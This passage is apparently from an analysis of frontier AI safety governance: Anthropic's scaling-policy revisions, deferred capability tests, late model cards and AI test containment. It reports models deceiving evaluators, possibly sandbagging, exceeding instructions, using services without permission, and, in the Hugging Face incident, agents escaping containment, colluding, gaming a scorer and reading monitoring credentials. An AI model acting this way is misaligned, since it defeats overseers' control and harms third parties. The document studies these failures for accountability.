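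On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. After the change, it excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It still covered basic insider risk, but only from employees without access to the systems that process the weights.

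Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it had not finished testing whether the model needed them.

Anthropic called the change minor and gave three reasons for it. First, with biological, chemical and similar weapons, the company worried mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. Second, it argued that few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so they did not add much to the risk. Third, it said the danger from models that could automate entry-level AI research generally came from the AI itself carrying out sabotage inside the company, which doesn't depend on stolen weights.

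The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but a thief could also publish the weights, which would permanently give everyone an unguarded model. The point about numbers is weaker, because one theft is enough. If 20 employees have the necessary access and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is nearly 10 per cent. The point about sabotage leaves out a competitor or state that steals such a model to speed up its own AI research.

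Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate security. The company kept this requirement but made it easier to meet, much as some federal agencies kept their safety practices but decided that fewer systems needed them.

### What version 3 made optional

Anthropic dropped most of its unilateral conditions on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

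Security against states is now mostly a recommendation. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need roughly RAND level 4 security for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

In the second case, the recommendations also cover insiders. A developer should be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard, which is much stricter than the ASL-3 rule it relaxed in 2025.

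Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has the same structure. Anthropic still commits to:

- Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.
- Publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- Maintain a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.
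- Obtain approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create.
- Commission an outside review of some risk reports.

The policy requires the outside review when the Trust asks for one, or when a report on a model that has passed the AI research threshold leaves out so much that the public can't judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for those comments before it uses the model.

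Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Amodei says the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have a clear enough lead for the first promise to matter. The company can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

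In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. That threshold is one of two points at which it recommends security of roughly RAND level 4. Its policy does not require it to stop, whatever level its security has reached.

### The roadmap as a remediation plan

Anthropic describes the roadmap as a "forcing function", a public commitment that helps many teams coordinate and prioritize safety work. It is much like a POA&M, but with looser terms.

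| Design choice | Defence contractor's POA&M | Anthropic's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Which items may wait | Minor ones, 22 at most | Any that Anthropic chooses |
| For how long | 180 days | A date for each goal, which Anthropic can change |
| Substitute meanwhile | None required | Existing ASL-3 protections |
| Who checks the fix | The firm or an outside assessor | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports |
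| What happens if the date passes | The conditional status expires | Anthropic discloses the failure in a risk report |

A contractor's plan also names an owner for each item. Anthropic's public roadmap groups goals by area, such as security or alignment, but doesn't name a person responsible for each one. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, is in charge of carrying out the policy as a whole.

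The roadmap does better than the POA&M on substitutes because Anthropic has to keep its current protections while it works on stronger ones. But those protections are designed for weaker attackers, so much of the risk from states remains.

Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same goal, Anthropic notes that security depends on its weakest link, which is a good reason not to measure it by whether most of the improvements are complete. Under CMMC, a bidder can lose a contract solely because it lacks multi-factor authentication.

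Anthropic now also has a target date for its protections against insiders. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. If this works, the company may be better protected against insiders than ASL-3 required, but it can keep training models while it tries again if the first attempt fails.

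### Which goals Anthropic has met

Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goals that the company has completed, changed or retired.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on retaining customers' data to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Study a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
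| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Build a tool to verify which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Prototype built |
| Check that models and training follow Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly met |
| Find ways past safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

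This is a decent record, and some of the work is substantial. For the last of these goals, Anthropic compared an automated system with the people it pays to find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took a day or two, while the human testers had taken weeks or months.

The postponed goal, the most relevant to weight theft, was to learn what Anthropic's work would be like on isolated networks with extreme security. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could concentrate on the main security goal. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible in the next year or two. By October it had built prototype environments and listed the controls it would need, but had put less work into physical security.

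That seems a sensible use of scarce engineers, and a fixed 180-day limit might have led to a worse decision. But Anthropic both granted the extension and decided the result was good enough. It retired the constitution goal in much the same way, 18 days after the target date, having tested its safety arguments less extensively than planned. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

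The number of completed goals is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. The company chose goals it expected to be achievable, and several were reports or prototypes. None required the company to hold back a model if it missed the goal.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that a single developer may be unable to reach the highest levels of security, which is consistent with RAND's view of level 5.

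Competitive pressure is a weaker reason to defer weight security than to defer most other safeguards. A developer that delays a release to improve its filters may lose customers to a less careful rival. Improving security also takes time, but it protects the lead that Anthropic says it needs, because that rival, or someone worse, may steal a poorly secured model.

Another reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Any rule that depends on what a model can do faces this difficulty. A developer can apply the safeguards whenever it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but that becomes expensive when the next safeguard is protection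 against theft by states.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the new version in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He had long promoted the older kind of commitment. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model gained a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary.

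One reader replied to the post that, in several years of conversations, Anthropic employees had never described the promise as conditional on other companies making similar ones. At most, they had said the company would revise the policy as it learned more. The reader argued that Anthropic could have written the condition down if the promise had always depended on competitors.

From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The exception applied only after a competitor had done this, and by its own account, Anthropic rewrote the policy before the situation it feared had arisen.

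The case for achievable goals is that staff work towards them, whereas they may ignore a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. Anthropic cites its ASL-3 protections as a successful forcing function. But it built them under the old policy, when failing to finish them could have meant a pause, so they are better evidence for a hard gate than for a goal without consequences.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he thinks the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments on whether to release a model. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, he writes, but "They decide what is a good argument." He is mostly right about releases, though Anthropic has to publish its reasoning, and outsiders can criticise it. Mowshowitz picks out the risk reports, the roadmap and the points at which executives or the board can veto a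 major advance as the parts that seem to matter most.

GovAI was more sympathetic because it preferred honesty about the company's limits to promises the company wouldn't keep. That is a fair defence of the 2026 rewrite, but it is less reassuring about the original promise, which other people had relied on for more than two years. GovAI also notes that frameworks like this one were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so their weaknesses could affect more than one company.

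### Why companies rewrite their own gates

Anthropic had changed inconvenient rules before. In 2024 it finished a round of capability evaluations three days late, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

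Each change had a plausible explanation. The shorter interval, for example, had led to rushed tests. But a company that writes a rule, interprets it and pays for any delay has the strongest motive to find fault with the rule just before it applies. The company is also likely to find real faults then, because the people trying to meet a requirement examine it most closely. An outsider can't easily tell whether that motive or a real fault led to the May 2025 change.

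Governments also change their gating requirements, as the Department of Defense did with the first version of CMMC. That revision took years and drew hundreds of public comments. Anthropic can change its own requirements with only its board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, and may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

Some revisions have strengthened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. A notice period would help distinguish such improvements from convenient exceptions. For example, Anthropic could apply any weaker security standard only to models whose training starts at least six months after it announces the change.

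OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is closer to Anthropic's older approach. A model with "High" capabilities needs matching security controls, and OpenAI would halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate controls. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

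The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends level 2 for a model that could help with biological weapons and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The company warns that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless other developers adopt them too. All three developers have therefore made some allowance for what their competitors do.

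### The six-week delay in November 2026

Anthropic then imposed a delay that its policy did not clearly require. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific security incident prompted the decision.

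Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Just before training is the right stage for a security gate, because there are no weights to steal until training begins. The delay is also some evidence against the argument that competition makes unilateral delay impossible, although six weeks is much shorter than the time Anthropic might need to reach RAND level 4.

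Some readers suspected that the delay would hold Anthropic back less than it seemed. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators from METR and two other organisations now work inside Anthropic with what Johnson calls "employee-like access", so they may be able to tell whether the pause is real.

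Amodei does not want this to remain voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to build AI safely. Ortutay reports that he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic voluntarily made a similar promise in 2023. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports strong federal rules but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he would presumably want a law to require more than the company now does.

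## Dangerous-capability tests before a model is released

A law that blocks AI models above a certain capability, as Amodei wants, works only if somebody tests what each model can do. Developers run capability evaluations for this purpose. They also run alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or goes beyond its instructions. When a company promises to "evaluate" a model before release, it may be promising up to four things, and it can defer any one of them without the others:

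- Running the tests.
- Acting on the result, by adding safeguards, delaying the release or cancelling it.
- Outside checking, in which a government institute or independent evaluator tests the model or reviews the developer's tests.
- Publishing a report, usually called a model card or system card.

Publishing a test report late usually does the least direct harm, because the report doesn't change what the model can do. But until it appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company ran the tests.

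### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025, according to a review by the security company Promptfoo (*Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Google did not publish a model card at launch. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. A longer report followed in late June.

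Critics said Google had broken its public promises. At the White House in July 2023, it had agreed to publish a report with safety evaluation results for every major release more powerful than existing models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Google called any suggestion it had reneged "inaccurate" and said the detailed report would come once the final version was fully available.

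Google and its critics disagreed partly about when the report was due. Google counted from general availability, while its critics counted from the day the public could first use the model. The critics' date makes more sense for a safety report, because people can misuse a model just as easily while it is labeled a "preview". OMB's exemption for pilots has a similar weakness.

By Google's account, then, only publication was late. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company could confirm it in April, when Google did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. After British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust, the company said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. It is unclear from the statement, in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*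 (2025), whether they examined it before the March launch.

In the April card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, "including one coming soon". It dropped this promise from the opening paragraph when it updated the card on 9 May, possibly because it had decided to put the results in the longer report.

Google was not the only company to do this. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. A full report takes time, so a developer could reasonably publish some of the detail later. But if the tests are complete, a short summary of the tests, their results and who else checked them should take a few days to write. Requiring that summary before release would prevent a company from launching a model without disclosing that the tests are unfinished.

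### Claude Opus 4 and the test that could wait

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, which was a more important thing to defer than a report. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

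Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why it wasn't clear whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The model did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. But the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it.

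Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards anyway and continued testing. It had started preparing them after launching Sonnet 3.7, whether or not the next model would need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, its policy also required the higher standard for any model not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so the standard applied while testing was unfinished.

The table shows why this was a reasonable deferral.

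| What the model can actually do | With the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards | With ASL-3 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Below the ASL-3 threshold | Adequate | Stricter than necessary |
| Above it, but below the ASL-4 threshold | Too weak | Adequate |
| Above the ASL-4 threshold | Too weak | Too weak |

Because Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards in place, it did not urgently need to know whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It still needed to know that the model was below the ASL-4 threshold, which it established before release. In general, a developer can postpone a capability test if it already has the safeguards that the worst plausible result would require.

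This arrangement also gives the developer a reason to finish the test. ASL-3 includes automatic filters that screen requests and answers. These filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work, and Anthropic could remove them if it found that Opus 4 did not need them. A drug company with accelerated approval, by contrast, has a reason to delay its trial, because it can keep selling the drug while the trial is unfinished.

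The deferral is justified only to the extent that the safeguards work, and Anthropic assessed those itself. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Testers had found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them.

OpenAI used the same approach in 2026 with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra's cyberattack capabilities might have reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then applied its strictest security controls to work on Astra and paused many tasks until they met the new standard. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion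 before tightening its controls, the model could have spent up to 25 days under weaker ones.

Precaution used a lot of resources, though. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The approach also fails when no adequate safeguards exist for the worst plausible result. A developer in that position has to finish the test before going further, or at least pause while it builds the safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy required such a pause, but the company has since made most of that promise optional.

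### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people asked of it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task and used outside services without asking permission.

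Jain did not publicly state a pass mark. OpenAI's safety framework could not easily have supplied one, because its thresholds mostly concern a model's capabilities, and GPT-6.1 failed on its behaviour. In August the company had said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a better idea of what the company looks for. In one test, an automatic reviewer refused a model's command, and the testers watched whether the model tried to get around the refusal. GPT-6 Astra never did. Another test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried it. GPT-6.1 presumably did worse than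 its predecessor on tests of this kind, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. If OpenAI followed this procedure, the executives who cancelled the launch would have benefited from it.

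That is decent evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad test result even when no law requires it to. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could keep selling it. OpenAI could also lower the pass mark for the next model without anyone outside the company noticing, because the mark isn't public.

In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. These results would fit a rule that a new model must behave about as well as the one already on sale, but such a rule is reassuring only if the older model was safe enough.

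### How firmly companies promise to stop

OpenAI stopped a release without having published a precise promise to do so. Most other developers' promises are also imprecise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

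Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
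| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

Companies could improve governance fairly quickly because good examples already exist. Analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and which test results should trigger action, is harder to improve. Even a company that combined the best existing practices would score only 28 per cent.

Under the SaferAI benchmark, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve the safeguards a model needs. Most companies described such steps with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the level of risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together.

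METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company policies, which sounds more encouraging. Both findings can be true, because a policy can include such a condition but word it so loosely that the company never has to stop.

The scores rate written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark builds on an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. Several companies have changed their frameworks since. But the vague wording is a problem whatever the exact scores, because a promise to test achieves little if the company hasn't said which result would make it stop.

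### Before release or before internal use

Most public argument about testing concerns release, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for weeks or months. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong post about that model's system card, notes that GPT-6.1 already existed. Employees, automated research systems and anything connected to them can be exposed to a model that no customer has used.

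In 2026 OpenAI let some staff use an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes got around restrictions that would have made earlier models give up. It once posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

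If a company tests models for dangerous capabilities only before release, models it keeps internal are never tested, and this gap may be widening. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some staff were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

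The companies' own rules cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the requirement applied to no model before August 2026. OpenAI monitored its riskiest internal work before then, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. Anthropic can use a model internally without waiting for an outside review.

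OpenAI has since moved some of its requirements earlier. In August it paused one type of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests at the internal stage.

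The right time for a test depends on who could be hurt first:

- Tests of whether customers could misuse a model can wait until release, provided the weights are secure.
- Tests that determine how well the company must protect the weights have to take place during training, because a thief could take an unfinished model.
- Tests for hacking ability and unauthorised actions should come before the company gives the model tools and access to its own systems.

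A developer can't test for an ability before the model has it, so tests during training would have to be repeated at set intervals. If a test is overdue, the developer should either stop the training run or apply the safeguards that the worst plausible result would require.

OpenAI's staff discovered the problems with its long-running model by using it, and no fixed set of tests would have revealed them all. Banning internal use until testing is complete could therefore prevent some of the most useful testing. This is a good reason to let a small group use a model under close monitoring before then, but it doesn't justify starting with the whole company.

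A fixed waiting period would be a poor substitute for either kind of testing, because two weeks might be enough for one model but far too short for another. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

### Whether the tests are good enough

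Some people object that today's tests are too immature to decide whether a company may release a model. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. They might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. According to Transformer, an AI publication, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". One OpenAI researcher said he was very worried that the model was already doing so on safety-related tasks.

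This makes Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's two behavioural tests harder to interpret. Astra may be much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

Suppose that 20 per cent of new models are unsafe, and that a dangerous-capability test flags half of the unsafe models and 5 per cent of the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 12 per cent chance of being unsafe, and one that fails has about a 71 per cent chance. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test, so that it flags only 10 per cent of them, those chances become about 19 per cent and 33 per cent.

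| Share of unsafe models the test flags | Chance a model is unsafe if it passes | Chance a model is unsafe if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |

The developer learns almost nothing when a model passes the weaker test, so a pass should never be enough to permit release. Failing even an immature test is still a good reason to hold the model back and investigate.

Capability tests are also more reliable when they find a dangerous ability than when they don't, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working cyberattack. When experts tested Astra on a well-protected web browser, it found previously unknown flaws and used them to take control of the computer running the browser. That result is strong evidence of danger whether or not Astra had detected that it was being tested.

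When a capability test is inconclusive, the developer can treat the model as if it has the dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Releasing the model because nobody has proved it dangerous would repeat the NRC's mistake at Davis-Besse. This precaution will delay or restrict some harmless models, but that also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests.

A harder problem is that making release depend on a test can make the test less reliable. After a model fails, the developer can make the next one safer or, perhaps unintentionally, just better at passing. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, says the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. This makes a good score less convincing, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to pass.

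Developers can reduce the problem by using several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Outside evaluators could also help by keeping some of their tests secret from the developer, so that it can't train a model to pass them. OpenAI began letting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, though, OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision, so an outside evaluator that finds a serious problem can't stop the release.

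## Containment and monitoring of AI agents during tests

A dangerous-capability test can itself cause harm if the model escapes the test environment. Cybersecurity tests are especially risky because the tester asks the model to break into something and turns off the filters that would normally block such a request. Containment and monitoring are then the main protections left, and several developers had incidents in 2026 because one of them was missing or failed.

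### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

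| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | An alert links suspicious activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
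| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and remedies, some of them unfinished |

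KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' first action to 9 July and their last to the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

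METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside account of the incident's scale. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible exercises, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the main motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

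OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports part of this explanation. There were 198 exercises that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble, but they were also the hardest exercises, which are useful for showing that a new model is more capable than the last.

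### What OpenAI had not secured

OpenAI tested the containment before relying on it. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in outside software, so the containment might well have passed another check before the first run.

The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had discovered two days earlier that agents had taken over one of its internal services. It blocked the route it had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The agents were back on the internet by the next day. The leaders handling the problem had not understood why the message board mattered, although another team had seen some of the activity in May.

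Spanair's mechanics made a similar mistake when they deferred a repair without finding out what had caused the fault. The nuclear rule on safety limits is a better model, because a reactor that has exceeded a limit can't restart without the regulator's permission. A comparable rule for AI tests would have kept ExploitGym switched off until somebody understood how the agents had got out and what they were doing together.

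Monitoring was also incomplete. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight.

An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, they let the run continue. Even on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

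OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. After Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general wanted much the same reversal of the burden of proof.

OpenAI now also requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has restricted internet access and is moving risky work into stronger test environments. In August it was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. METR did not examine these remedies, so the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

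### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about how closely it controlled such tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

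Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards.

The argument that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape is fairly strong, since its own timeline includes three warnings before 7 July. It would be harder to show that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is hard to judge without knowing how serious the undisclosed ones were.

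California is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which set no containment standard for AI tests. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to the company than a fine of that size. But such an order, like the end of a cure period, would come months after the harm.

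### Anthropic's four cases

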